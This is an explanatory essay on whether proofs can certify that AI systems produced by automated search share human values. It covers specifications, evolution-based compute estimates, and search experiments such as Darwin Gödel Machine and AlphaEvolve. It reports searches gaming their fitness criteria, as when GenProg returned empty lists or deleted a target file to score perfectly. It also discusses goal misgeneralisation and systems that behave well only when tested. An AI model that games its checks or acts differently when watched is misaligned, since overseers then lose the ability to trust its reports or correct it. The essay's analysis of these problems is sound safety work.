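# Can formal verification certify that AI systems found by automated search share human values?

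## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer program has a stated property in every case the statement covers. Engineers have applied it to compilers, cryptographic code and operating systems. Automated search generates candidate designs, scores them and builds new candidates from the best, with little or no human design. Biological evolution works similarly without anyone running it, and it produced human intelligence over billions of years. Some researchers hope that automated search could find intelligent systems far faster, and that formal verification could ensure they are systems people would want.

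Adam Chlipala, a professor of computer science at MIT, made the most explicit case for this in a 2026 series of posts on his blog, *Structure and Guarantees*. He specialises in compilers with machine-checked proofs, and his Fiat Cryptography project produces arithmetic code that every major web browser now includes. He thinks that proofs can speed up the search for new intelligence and guarantee that any system it finds agrees with us on important matters. How credible this is depends mostly on which properties the proofs would establish.

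### Specifications, proofs and checkers

A specification is the exact statement, in logic, of the property to prove. *How Does Formal Verification Affect Software Testing?* gives two examples. One is that no run of a program dereferences a null pointer (roughly, follows an address that leads nowhere). The other is Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure people or let them come to harm. Unlike the null-pointer rule, which refers only to things inside the computer, Asimov's rule refers to people and harm, and according to the article, we know extremely little about what verifying it would involve.

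People often write specifications and proofs with a proof assistant, a program such as Rocq, Isabelle or Lean. According to *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025), proofs are attractive because their guarantees extend to odd edge cases that nobody thought to test. A proof in one of these systems is a file containing a long sequence of steps, each of which applies one rule from a fixed list. A proof checker is a small program that confirms that every step follows the rules.

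This explains why checking is quick even when finding is hard, a point Chlipala develops in *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*. Someone looking for a proof has to choose at every step among many rules and helpful intermediate facts, and may look for years, whereas the checker makes no choices. So a programmer, who presumably knows why the program works, can do the hard part once and ship the proof with the code, and a stranger can check it without trusting the programmer. Computer scientists call this proof-carrying code, a term from George Necula's doctoral thesis. The word "certificate" is a little broader and means a proof, or other machine-checkable evidence, that a given system meets a given specification.

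A verifier, the tool that passes or rejects systems, is sound if it never passes a system that lacks the property and complete if it never rejects one that has it. A verifier can trivially be sound by rejecting everything, or complete by passing everything. Achieving both is difficult because most interesting properties of program behaviour are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every program. It is even harder for a black-box verifier, which has access only to inputs and outputs, not the code. Proof-carrying code keeps soundness but gives up some completeness, because the checker rejects a good program if its supplier cannot find the proof.

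Soundness in practice also depends on what Chlipala, in *AI alignment at which abstraction level*, calls the trusted base, meaning every line of code where a bug could lead to acceptance of something that does not match its author's intent. It includes the checker and may include the operating system and the processor. Mismatched specifications can also make a system unsafe. *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* describes a hypothetical application whose proof assumes that reading the 101st item of a 100-item list returns a safe default value, while the proof of the compiler (the program that translates the application into machine code) allows any behavior in that case. Both proofs are valid, but the combination is unsafe. Chlipala's remedy is to prove application, compiler and hardware together as one theorem, as he and his collaborators did for an internet-controlled light bulb. A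 harmful mismatch between the layers then makes the proof fail, and an auditor need only read the top and bottom specifications. The combined proof does not guard against a mistake in the top specification, where any requirement about what people want would probably appear.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose a program is meant to sort lists of whole numbers into increasing order. There are more than 10^192 different lists of ten 64-bit numbers alone, so testing can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

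A proof gets around this by using the way lists are built up. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* explains the idea with the natural numbers. Every natural number can be reached from zero by repeatedly adding one, so a claim holds for all of them if it holds for zero and if, whenever it holds for one number, it also holds for the next. Lists work the same way, since every list is either empty or one item in front of a shorter list. Insertion sort, for example, leaves an empty list alone. Given a longer list, it sets the first item aside, sorts the rest, and puts the item back just before the first element that is at least as large. To prove it correct, one shows that inserting an item into an ordered list yields another ordered list, with the same items as before plus the new one. The empty list is already in order, so a list of one item is sorted correctly, hence a list of two,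 and so on, which means this short argument covers infinitely many inputs.

Suppose the specification requires only that the output be in order, meaning that for any two positions i < j, the item at i is no greater than the item at j. Insertion sort meets this specification. So does a program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list, because an empty list has no two positions to compare. The proof takes one line and the checker correctly accepts it, even though the program is useless for sorting.

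A second condition fixes this by requiring every value to occur exactly as many times in the output as in the input. If it required only that the same values appear, a program could drop duplicates and turn 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2. With both conditions, each list of whole numbers has exactly one acceptable output, so a program that always meets them can no longer give a wrong answer.

This has happened in a real search. GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolutionary search. It mutates the code, runs human-written tests, and keeps the variants that pass the most. The number of tests passed is its fitness criterion, the rule by which a search decides which candidates to keep. *The artificial life lesson*, citing a 2020 collection of such cases, reports that researchers gave GenProg a sorting program and tests that measured only whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that returned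 an empty list. People still write tests like that. *The Specification Spectrum* recommends replacing a few hand-picked examples with a general property that software checks on thousands of random lists. Its sample property requires only that each item be no greater than the next, so a program that returns an empty list would pass every time. The hand-picked examples cover far fewer inputs but check each output more fully. One requires 1, 3, 2 to become 1, 2, 3, which would have caught the error.

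Search makes this kind of mistake more dangerous than it is in ordinary programming, where a human who misread the specification would probably still write something that sorts. Returning an empty list is about the fastest thing a program can do, so a search that selects for speed will favor it.

Even the repaired specification leaves things out, such as a limit on running time. In *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, Chlipala gives a subtler example of an email server that may list an employee's messages in any order. The server could meet that specification and still choose the order based on what is in the boss's inbox, so that every correct answer leaks a secret. If the specification fixes the order, the server's response time may leak the secret instead. *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* warns that one may end up verifying the wrong thing.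 Its formal specification of a sorting function is long, even though sorting is about as easy to specify as anything.

### Five stages, from lifeless matter to search with proofs

Chlipala presents the history of intelligence as a staircase with five steps. The steps differ mainly in who or what judges the candidates, and how soon.

The lowest step is lifeless matter, which changes without any selection among the changes. The second is natural selection, in which genes copy themselves with small mutations, and survival and reproduction determine which copies persist. This is slow, because an animal poorly suited to its surroundings may live for years before it dies or fails to reproduce. At the third step, animals judge one another through sexual selection and costly signals of quality. A signal can reveal an ability long before the animal needs it, and culture can change what animals look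 for. But an animal can signal well and still have a serious flaw, just as software can pass good tests and still have a serious bug, and no animal can inspect another's brain the way a programmer can read code.

The fourth stage is the present one, in which human programmers design AI agents. They mostly rely on testing. In principle they could work out an agent's behaviour from its code, but Chlipala concedes that this is difficult for any sizeable program, even within a close-knit team. It is harder between rival teams, because vetting a competitor's idea before adopting it takes someone nearly as expert as its inventor, and an unscrupulous team might publish ideas it knows to be bad.

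At the fifth stage, an automated search produces each new agent together with a proof that it meets a suitable specification. Sceptical outsiders can recheck the proof with little computation or use cryptography to delegate the rechecking. Chlipala describes the result as a fitness criterion that takes almost no time to evaluate yet covers every situation the agent might have to handle. Such a proof would assess the agent across all these situations before it acts in any of them, whereas natural selection tests an animal only in the life it happens to lead.

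He draws two conclusions from this, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that new levels of intelligence might appear in much less time than evolution needed to produce ours. The second is that the same method might guarantee that the new intelligences agree with us "in important dimensions". He hedges both conclusions, the second more than the first.

The conclusion about speed sets a low bar, because human engineers at the fourth stage already work much faster than natural selection with hardly any proofs. The comparison that matters is between automated search with proofs and automated search with tests, and the staircase helps less with that than it seems to. Checking a proof is nearly instant, but the time spent on each candidate also includes finding the proof, which Chlipala names as one of two hurdles. Lean (2026), the project behind the proof assistant, reports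 that one standard technique, which automatically turns code and specifications into a list of statements to prove, has not scaled so far inside proof assistants. Chlipala's group documented the problem for Rocq. AI may well clear this hurdle. Kleppmann expects it to bring verification into mainstream software engineering, and *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, though sceptical about much else, bets on AI with far more than human skill at constructing proofs.

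Even if proofs took less effort to produce, a search would still need a way to rank imperfect candidates, and a proof checker only accepts or rejects. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* notes that there is no principled way to tell a proof that is almost done from one that is nowhere near. Chlipala's own leading example, the code-search tool CryptOpt, ranks candidates by measured running time and uses the proof only to confirm that the winner computes the right function. Proofs can still speed up a search indirectly, because a sound checker lets it take suggestions from an untrusted source, such as a language model, and discard the bad ones. But somebody would still have to find a good measure of intelligence, which proofs do not supply.

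Chlipala also argues from the fact that AI agents, unlike people, have source code to analyse. Much of what current systems do comes from learned numerical weights, and in *Subversion resistance for free from formal verification* he grants that there is no way to prove in advance that learned components will not surprise us. He expects important parts of future systems to be ordinary software, so his case does not rest on proving things about neural networks, and he favours methods that generate programs that are correct from the start. His case therefore depends on a prediction about how people will build intelligent systems, and so far the field has mostly relied on learned components instead.

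On the agreement conclusion, he warns that if the specification does not match our true objectives, a proof may leave us worse off than no proof, because it brings a false sense of security. His other hurdle is the specification itself, and he asks what correctness or safety would mean for a powerful AI agent. He believes the prospects for resolving this are good, but in the post that makes the argument he leaves the details for later. The later posts contain some partial remedies, including a menu of permitted behaviours from which a system picks one, and a proposal to study the problem first on compilers that improve themselves. They also contain further doubts. In *Subversion resistance for free from formal verification* he expects superintelligent systems to have such wide latitude that their proper conduct will "defy concise specification".

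Readers' comments under the posts are brief and mostly point to related work. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* gives a fuller opposing view, though it dates from 2025 and so is not a reply. Its author, who also works in formal methods, dismisses as a straw man the plan of writing alignment into a specification and proving that the AI meets it. On this view, any specification of human morality would have loopholes, and a system under strong pressure to score well would find them. The empty list is a small example of such a loophole. Chlipala does not really dispute the danger, and compares specifications to wishes that a genie grants too literally. The two disagree about whether better engineering of specifications can prevent it.

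### What a certificate could establish

"Certified" could mean at least three things about a system that a search has found, and they are far from equally hard to establish.

The most modest claim is that the search applied its fitness criterion correctly, so that the system it kept scored best, under the announced rule, among the candidates it tried. This claim is about a finished computation whose rule, candidates and scores all exist as data, so someone with enough computing power could check it by running the search again. *The artificial life lesson* describes another experiment, in which GenProg's fitness score came from comparing a program's output with a target file. One candidate deleted the file and received a perfect score. Requiring a certificate that every comparison had used the original target would have exposed this, but not the empty list, which got its score from a bad rule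 that was applied correctly.

Establishing that the system's behaviour has a stated property is harder, because the claim covers every possible run, so repeating the computation cannot settle it. The proof has to follow how the candidate works, and a design produced by blind variation may have no simple explanation. Somebody also has to choose the property. If it concerns effects outside the computer, the proof needs a world model, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings, and is only as reliable as that description. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* distinguishes the gap between program and specification, which a proof closes, from the gap between specification and world, which it leaves open.

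Still, a certificate of behaviour can guarantee more than its specification states. Chlipala points out in *Subversion resistance for free from formal verification* that proving a system meets a specification which forbids at least one possible behaviour also rules out attackers who can run code of their choice, since they could make the system do what is forbidden. Even the specification "the output is in order" rules them out, because an attacker with full control could make the program print 3, 1, 2. The argument does not cover an attacker with partial control, who might only be able to do harm that the specification permits.

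The hardest claim to establish is that the system's aims match human values. This requires a formal statement of human values, a formal definition of what it means for a piece of software to aim at something, and a proof that connects the two. Behaviour alone may not show what a system aims at. Two shopping agents could each have a proof that they never exceed their owner's credit limit. One stays under the limit because it is trying to serve the owner. The other tries to buy as much as it can, but a check in its code blocks orders that would exceed the limit. Both have the same certificate, but they will act differently in matters the limit does not cover. For example, only the second would spend the full limit every month on things the owner does not need.

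*When is misalignment just a bug* draws the boundary slightly differently. It argues that many misalignments are like ordinary bugs, which engineers can find and fix, often by improving the specification, but that this stops working once a system adapts strategically to how people evaluate it. Proofs should do better than tests here, because a system can behave well whenever it detects a test, while a sound proof about all inputs doesn't depend on how the system behaves during testing. However, a proof can only establish a property that someone has managed to write down.

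A system's aims would probably not matter if we could prove that it would never do anything we would object to, in any situation. But the specification for that proof would have to cover everything we might object to, which is most of what a statement of human values would contain. Writing it would therefore raise much the same difficulty as specifying human values.

Value alignment can refer to what a system does or to what it aims at, and Chlipala doesn't make clear which he means when he writes of agreement in important dimensions. On the narrow reading, he claims that proofs can guarantee agreement on properties someone has written down. On the broad reading, he claims that the new intelligences would share our values. His examples of working proofs, from cryptographic arithmetic to the light bulb, all concern behaviour.

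## What biological evolution shows about speed and about values

Chlipala's expectation that automated search will outpace natural selection has a long history. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in the 1970s that if natural selection could produce several kinds of intelligent animal, engineers should be able to produce intelligence too, just as birds and bats were evidence that flight was possible before anyone built an aeroplane. Mutations arise whether or not they will help, so people who can direct their search ought to need fewer attempts.

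Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, split this reasoning into two arguments. The first is that evolution's success suggests the problem isn't extremely hard, so clever engineers will solve it by some method. This relies heavily on confidence in the engineers, and anyone confident enough in them would expect them to solve even problems that defeat blind search, without needing evolution as evidence. The second argument is that computers will soon be fast enough to run the evolutionary search again. This is closer to what Chlipala has in mind, and it depends on how much computation the search would take, which people have tried to estimate.

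### The cost of running evolution again

Shulman and Bostrom count only evolution since the first nervous systems, because engineers already have electric power and don't need to reinvent the chemistry of cells. The world has about 10^19 insects. Giving each one the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, a generous estimate, makes 10^24 neurons, which they multiply by ten to include all other animals. Simulating one neuron for one second takes about 1,000 arithmetic operations with a very simple model and 1.2 million with an electrically realistic one. The most detailed models need up to 10,000 times more than that, while models that lump neurons together need 100 to 1,000 times fewer than the simple one. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer must also run a billion times faster than real time. They conclude that it would have to perform between 10^31 and 10^44 operations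 per second.

The upper figure follows from these inputs, but the lower one looks like a mistake. At one operation per neuron per second, the product is 10^25 × 10^9 = 10^34. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the whole run would take between 3 × 10^41 and 3 × 10^51 operations. The fastest supercomputer of 2012 performed 10^16 operations per second, and they thought that even another century of progress at the usual rate would not be enough.

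Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, reached a figure near the bottom of that range by a different method. She wanted to know how much computation it would take to train an AI system that transforms the economy. One of her six reference points, the "evolution anchor", is the computation done in all animal brains since the first neurons appeared, roughly 600 million years or 10^16 seconds ago. She assumes that the typical ancestor was something like a nematode, a tiny worm, that 10^21 of them were alive at any time, and that each performed 10,000 operations per second. That makes 10^25 operations per second, or 10^41 over the whole period. The arithmetic is correct to within a factor of two, because the number of seconds is rounded.

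Both calculations put all the world's nervous systems at about 10^25 operations per second, but the agreement is partly luck. If every neuron needed the electrically realistic model, Shulman and Bostrom's minimum would be about a million times larger. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, tried a check that avoids counting animals. They calculated how many operations the solar energy reaching Earth could power at the efficiency of a human brain (6 × 10^40) or a whole human body (2 × 10^40). They expect most of nature to be less efficient, so they treat these results as upper limits, which would make Cotra's figure slightly too high. An earlier estimate of the same kind, which used the physical minimum energy for a computation, was 10,000 to a million times larger.

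Cotra treats 10^41 mostly as a ceiling. She gives a 10% chance that it is the right guide to how much computation training would need, but about a 90% chance that this much or less would have been enough with 2020 methods. An efficient search would probably need far smaller populations than natural ones, which are as large as their habitat allows, and survival is a noisy test of ability. Shulman and Bostrom add that much of natural selection went into things like the arms race between immune systems and parasites. They couldn't say whether avoiding such waste would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10^5 or 10^25.

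### Ten seconds of evolution

Real training runs are far below the ceiling. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores. A reply under the same post notes that the largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them. Still, 10^26 is smaller than Cotra's figure by a factor of 10^15. By her numbers, the world's nervous systems perform 10^26 operations in ten seconds.

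Capable AI therefore did not require anything like a rerun of evolution. Cotra's overall forecast averaged over all her yardsticks and centred on the 2050s, which *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* now considers implausibly late.

But the factor of 10^15 reflects more than the advantage of directed search over blind search. Today's models learned largely from text that people wrote, so they start with knowledge people had already accumulated. The 10^26 operations do not include the computation needed to produce those people or their knowledge. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, gives a rough idea of how quickly that knowledge built up. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what each generation learns reached the next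 through culture, knowledge would still accumulate some 100,000 times faster than genetic change.

The training method also differs from the kind of search Chlipala describes. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, calculates which small change to each of the network's billions of numerical weights would reduce the error, then changes them all together. Natural selection has no such calculation and works only through which animals reproduce and how much. A search that generates programs and scores them similarly has only the scores to guide it.

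Recent progress therefore supports the loosest form of Chlipala's conclusion about speed, that new intelligence can appear much faster than ours did. It gives little support to the idea that searching over programs with proofs is the way to produce that intelligence. If anything, it is evidence against that idea, because the fastest method found so far produces learned weights, which he concedes are the hardest part of a system to prove anything about.

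### What the estimates leave out

Brains develop in an environment, so a rerun of evolution would have to simulate that environment as well as the animals. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that Cotra's figure covers only the neurons. He estimates that a very crude world, the computer game *Minecraft*, would take about 5 × 10^11 operations per second, which is negligible here. A whole planet with a realistic atmosphere could take vastly more, and he does not claim to know how much computation between these two extremes evolution would need.

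Suppose the simulated world gets as much computation as the brains, 10^25 operations per second, which would only double the total. Whether this is enough depends on which animals are simulated. Spread over the Earth's surface, it comes to about 2 × 10^12 operations per second for every plot ten metres square, or four copies of *Minecraft* per plot. That seems adequate for animals the size of a dog. Shared among 10^21 nematodes, however, it comes to 10,000 operations per second per worm, which is enough to simulate hardly any of a worm's surroundings. Ahuja and Schmidt originally set out to measure how much computation the environment would need, but gave up because they made so little progress.

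Shulman and Bostrom doubt that an artificial search would need a faithful copy of nature. They think an environment built to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better, and AI systems were already developing in very abstract settings, such as symbolic mathematics and simple games. Simulating a world accurately down to its microscopic physics would take an infeasible amount of computation. Putting the candidates into robots would provide real physics without having to simulate it, but Shulman and Bostrom estimate that evolution might then take millions of years again.

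Evolution is also faster than it looks. Testing one animal's fitness may take years, as Chlipala stresses, but natural selection tested an immense number of animals at once. It ran at 10^25 operations per second, a billion times the computing power of the best machine of 2012. Its trials are also not all random, since sex recombines genes that have already worked in both parents, and bacteria can pick up working genes from their neighbours. An automated search has far less hardware, so it can finish sooner only if it needs far fewer trials, which requires a fitness criterion that gives better guidance than survival does.

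### Only successful planets have anyone to ask

All of these estimates assume that evolution on Earth was typical, which it may not have been. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, every civilisation would find that it had evolved on their own planet, just as they would if it were common. This is an observation selection effect, because the evidence comes only from planets where intelligence evolved. If it is that rare, using 10^41 operations to simulate one planet's worth of evolution would almost certainly not produce it.

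How much we can infer from our own existence depends on an unsettled question in probability. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who exists. Everyone created on heads would be in one of those rooms, but only 1% of those created on tails would be, so heads is 100 times as likely as tails. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, you also count your existence as evidence for hypotheses with more people. That made tails 100 times as likely as heads before you saw the room number, so the two effects cancel and heads and tails are equally likely.

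The Self-Indication Assumption strongly favors the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily, because easy evolution produces many more observers like us. Someone who accepts the assumption should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve, even if the biological evidence favored the opposite by a trillion trillion to one. They should also be certain that there are infinitely many observers like us, provided they initially gave this any chance, so it seems unwise to rest a forecast on the assumption. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, our existence doesn't distinguish easy evolution from hard, and one has to look for evidence that luck in our own ancestry could not have produced.

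Other clever animals provide some evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a small wormlike creature with a primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses, crows and elephants have since evolved memory and tool use independently. Observers are bound to find intelligence among their own ancestors, but not in other lineages, so these cases suggest that getting from a simple nervous system to a crow is probably not very hard. They don't show how hard it was to evolve the first nervous systems, which all these animals inherited, or to get from crow-level to human intelligence. A crow's brain might also work in a way that doesn't scale up.

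Earth has been habitable for roughly 4.4 billion years and has about 1.1 billion left before the Sun makes it too hot. The physicist Brandon Carter found it suspicious that evolution took so much of the available time to produce intelligence, since nothing connects the pace of evolution to the lifetime of a star. If intelligence typically arose quickly, we should expect to find ourselves much earlier in Earth's history, and it would be a coincidence if the typical time just matched the Sun's lifetime. The remaining possibility is that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable, and that it evolved unusually fast on Earth by chance.

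The same dates limit how many improbable steps evolution is likely to have needed. A step is hard if its average waiting time is longer than the planet's whole habitable period. Among planets that complete n hard steps in time, the share that finish within the first 80% of the period, as Earth did, is 0.8^n. That is 51% for three steps, 21% for seven (the figure the economist Robin Hanson calculated), and about 1% for twenty. A long chain of hard steps is thus unlikely, and the model implies with high confidence that at most one occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. But the model can't show how improbable any single step was, and even one could have been hard enough to make a rerun of evolution fail.

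Machine learning supplies evidence that Shulman and Bostrom did not have in 2012. This selection effect does not bias the evidence from neural networks, because people would be here to ask the question whether or not the networks worked. Neural networks do so much with so little computation that it is less likely that some extraordinary difficulty lies between simple neurons and intelligence. The evidence would be stronger if the networks had not learned from humans.

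### Selected for one thing, wanting another

Evolution is also the basis of the best-known argument that a search can apply the right criterion and still produce something with the wrong aims. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies than their rivals, and it can't mismeasure this because the number of copies is itself the criterion. Yet few people think about spreading their genes from day to day. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, points out that our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. When their descendants became clever enough to understand what these urges were for, they invented condoms rather than adopting reproduction as their purpose.

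Soares's point applies even to a criterion that leaves nothing out, unlike the empty-list failure, where the tests were incomplete. Before people had effective contraception, a desire for sex and a desire for children led to similar numbers of children, so natural selection could not favour one over the other. The difference showed only when circumstances changed. Researchers have since produced the same effect, called goal misgeneralisation, in small trained agents.

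A certificate that natural selection had applied its criterion correctly would have been true, but it would not have helped anyone predict that humans would use condoms. A proof about behaviour might have been more useful. Nobody could have proved that early humans would maximise their descendants in every possible situation, because the claim is false, and the failed attempt would have been a warning. But the proof would have needed a world model in which contraception was possible, long before anyone had thought of it.

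### Does AI training work like evolution?

Pope thinks people should stop drawing lessons for AI from this history. He mainly disputes the "sharp left turn", a prediction that AI systems will suddenly become far more capable while their good behaviour fails to keep up, as supposedly happened with humans. He attributes the human case to an unusual arrangement in which natural selection influenced beliefs and plans only indirectly, by adjusting genes. Those genes shaped brains that then learned by themselves for decades, doing billions of times more learning than selection did. Almost all of that learning was lost at death until culture began to preserve it.

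Pope says that to repeat this, a developer would have to build a learning system whose objectives don't include human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the process that built it, and leave it unsupervised. He compares this to a car company fitting landmines as hubcaps. Ordinary training adjusts the model itself, and its developers can watch what happens and intervene.

This is a good objection to using condoms to predict how models trained by gradient descent will behave. It is much weaker against automated search for AI systems, because a search that designs learning agents and then lets them learn has the structure Pope describes. He doubts that anyone would spend several orders of magnitude more on the learning than on the search, since such nested methods have performed poorly. He cites one in which later researchers removed almost all of the inner learning and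 lost little performance. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2023, but it is a prediction about what will be efficient, and a successful automated search of the sort Chlipala hopes for would prove it wrong. Setting evolution aside also removes only one reason to expect mismatched aims, and gives no reason to expect that the aims will match.

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* accepts the comparison but disputes the result. It estimates that humans are more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape species, so natural selection got what it was selecting for, whatever individual humans may want. It also argues that if clever animals regularly lost interest in reproducing, we should find the ruins of extinct civilisations built by dinosaurs or elephants, and we don't. This second argument is weak because, as far as anyone knows, only one species has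 ever built a civilisation, and we can judge that single case only because our species survived.

Commenters under the post object that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not large populations. A gene that gives its carriers slightly more offspring than their neighbours but lowers the fertility of the whole species will spread until everyone has it, even if the species then dies out. The author replies that competition between groups and species works against such genes, and the critics answer that most selection happens within a population. The two sides agree about the facts of human behaviour but cannot agree on whether it counts as a success, because evolution, unlike a designed search, has no written criterion.

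The defence has a further problem when applied to AI, because it judges humans by their results so far. By that standard, a system could count as aligned while pursuing an entirely different goal, like the shopping agent that buys all it can under a hard credit limit. Another commenter notes that natural selection will eventually correct the drift, since people who want children will leave more descendants than people who don't. That is probably right, but the correction takes many generations and depends on continuous selection, whereas a certificate checked once before release provides no later correction.

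### Selfish machines and domesticated ones

A separate worry is that selection itself produces AI systems with bad character. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs Over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI systems already meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. They vary, new versions inherit traits from old ones, and the market keeps some and discards others. Hendrycks expects competition to push companies and armies to hand over more and more decisions to the most effective agents. He expects those agents to be deceptive and power-seeking, as the products of natural selection often are.

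The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept the three conditions but reject the conclusion Hendrycks draws from them. In *The Selfish Machine*, a summary of their paper, Boudry (2025) points out that dogs also meet the conditions, yet most dogs are friendly because breeders do not let the ones that bite people reproduce. On this view, selfishness comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses the parents. An animal is domesticated when humans control its reproduction, and by that test AI systems are domesticated, since people decide which ones to develop and release. Competition between companies need not change this if customers want safe products. For example, air travel is fiercely competitive and has become much safer.

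Aviation is a favourable example because passengers and regulators can see a crash, whereas a customer may be unable to tell a deceptive agent from an honest one. Boudry also concedes that domestication is incomplete even after thousands of years, since dogs still bite and cattle still struggle at slaughter. He agrees with Hendrycks that letting superintelligent systems compete in a truly Darwinian environment could be very dangerous. Friederich remains worried about AI for other reasons. The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest, and they differ mostly over how long humans will keep choosing which AI systems are used to produce the next ones.

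Automated search falls between their two cases. People write the fitness criterion, as a breeder would, but the procedure then picks the parents of every later generation. Whether this counts as domestication depends on how much of what people care about is in the criterion. Boudry quotes Darwin's remark that a breeder "can act only on external and visible characters". The same is true of any search that scores candidates by how they perform in tests, so it could breed agents that behave well when tested, for whatever reason. A criterion that includes proofs about a candidate's code would also select for internal traits that a breeder cannot see, but only those that someone has defined.

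## Experiments with automated search for algorithms and AI systems

Most automated searches so far use no proofs. They score each candidate by running it, much as natural selection does, but faster. Chlipala expects proofs to speed up the search further, so the speed of these experiments is the baseline for a search with proofs. In several of the experiments, a candidate scored very well by doing something nobody wanted.

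### From empty programs to language models

In 2019 the computer scientist Jeff Clune argued that people might reach general AI soonest by building an "AI-generating algorithm", a search that would design the AI automatically. It would have to find the structure of neural networks, their learning rules and their training environments. His main argument, like Moravec's, was that evolution had already produced general intelligence.

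A year later, Google researchers tried to discover learning rules with as little human help as possible. Their system, AutoML-Zero, started from empty programs, mutated them using roughly high-school mathematics, and kept the ones that learned best on small image-classification tasks. It rediscovered small neural networks and the standard way to train them. That is impressive from that starting point, but people had worked out both by the 1980s, and the search needed a great deal of computing power.

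Later searches mostly use a language model to propose the mutations. Random changes usually break a program, whereas a language model trained on an enormous amount of human code suggests changes that a programmer might try. The search then needs far fewer attempts, but it also starts with much of what programmers already know.

### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this method to build coding agents that rewrite their own code. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that would change itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Zhang and colleagues test each change instead. They think such proofs are impossible in practice, because whether a new tool helps a language model depends on the model's training and on the task.

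The search starts with one simple agent, a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) with two tools. One tool runs commands, and the other views files or overwrites them whole. In each round, the search picks a parent from an archive of agents. A separate language model reads the logs of a task the parent failed and proposes one improvement, which the parent then makes to its own code. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks and joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

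An agent that solves a fraction α of its tasks and already has n working children gets the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

and its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to w. A childless agent that solves half its tasks has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solves a fifth of them (0.047). Once the better agent has nine children, its weight drops to 0.05 and the two are about equally likely to be parents. Weak agents therefore always have some chance. This paid off, since the ancestors of the best agent included two that had scored lower than their own parents.

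After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in open-source Python projects, up from 20% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues also ran the search with the original agent making all the changes, and again keeping only the newest agent. Both versions did worse, but they also cost less, about $10,000 each on SWE-bench compared with $22,000 for the full version, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

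When a search picks the agent that scores highest on a small set of tasks, part of that score is probably luck. The best Polyglot agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks that the search used, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. Most of the improvement was real, though. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19% for the starting agent. It also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had not encountered during the search.

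The SWE-bench run took only two weeks to produce an agent about as good as the best open-source one whose results the benchmark's team had reproduced, though not as good as the best commercial ones. But the improvements were ones a competent engineer would have thought of, such as replacing one piece of text instead of overwriting a whole file, or making several attempts and having a model choose the best. The language model, which supplied most of the intelligence, stayed fixed throughout, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that newer models need less elaborate code around them. The experiment is good evidence that search can quickly improve the software surrounding a model, but it provides little evidence about whether search can find the model itself.

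### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general tool from Google DeepMind. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function to score each new version. Gemini language models propose edits to earlier programs drawn from a database, with other earlier programs as examples. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of suggestions from its models, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions, so users can run tests that take around 100 hours of computing for a single candidate.

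AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices in the ordinary way takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven, and applying his method at two levels reduces the 4 × 4 case to 49. AlphaEvolve found a method for complex numbers that takes 48, the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. It started from a standard optimisation program and reached the successful version in 15 mutations. The fitness criterion is close to ideal, because anyone can check exactly whether a method multiplies matrices correctly and count its multiplications.

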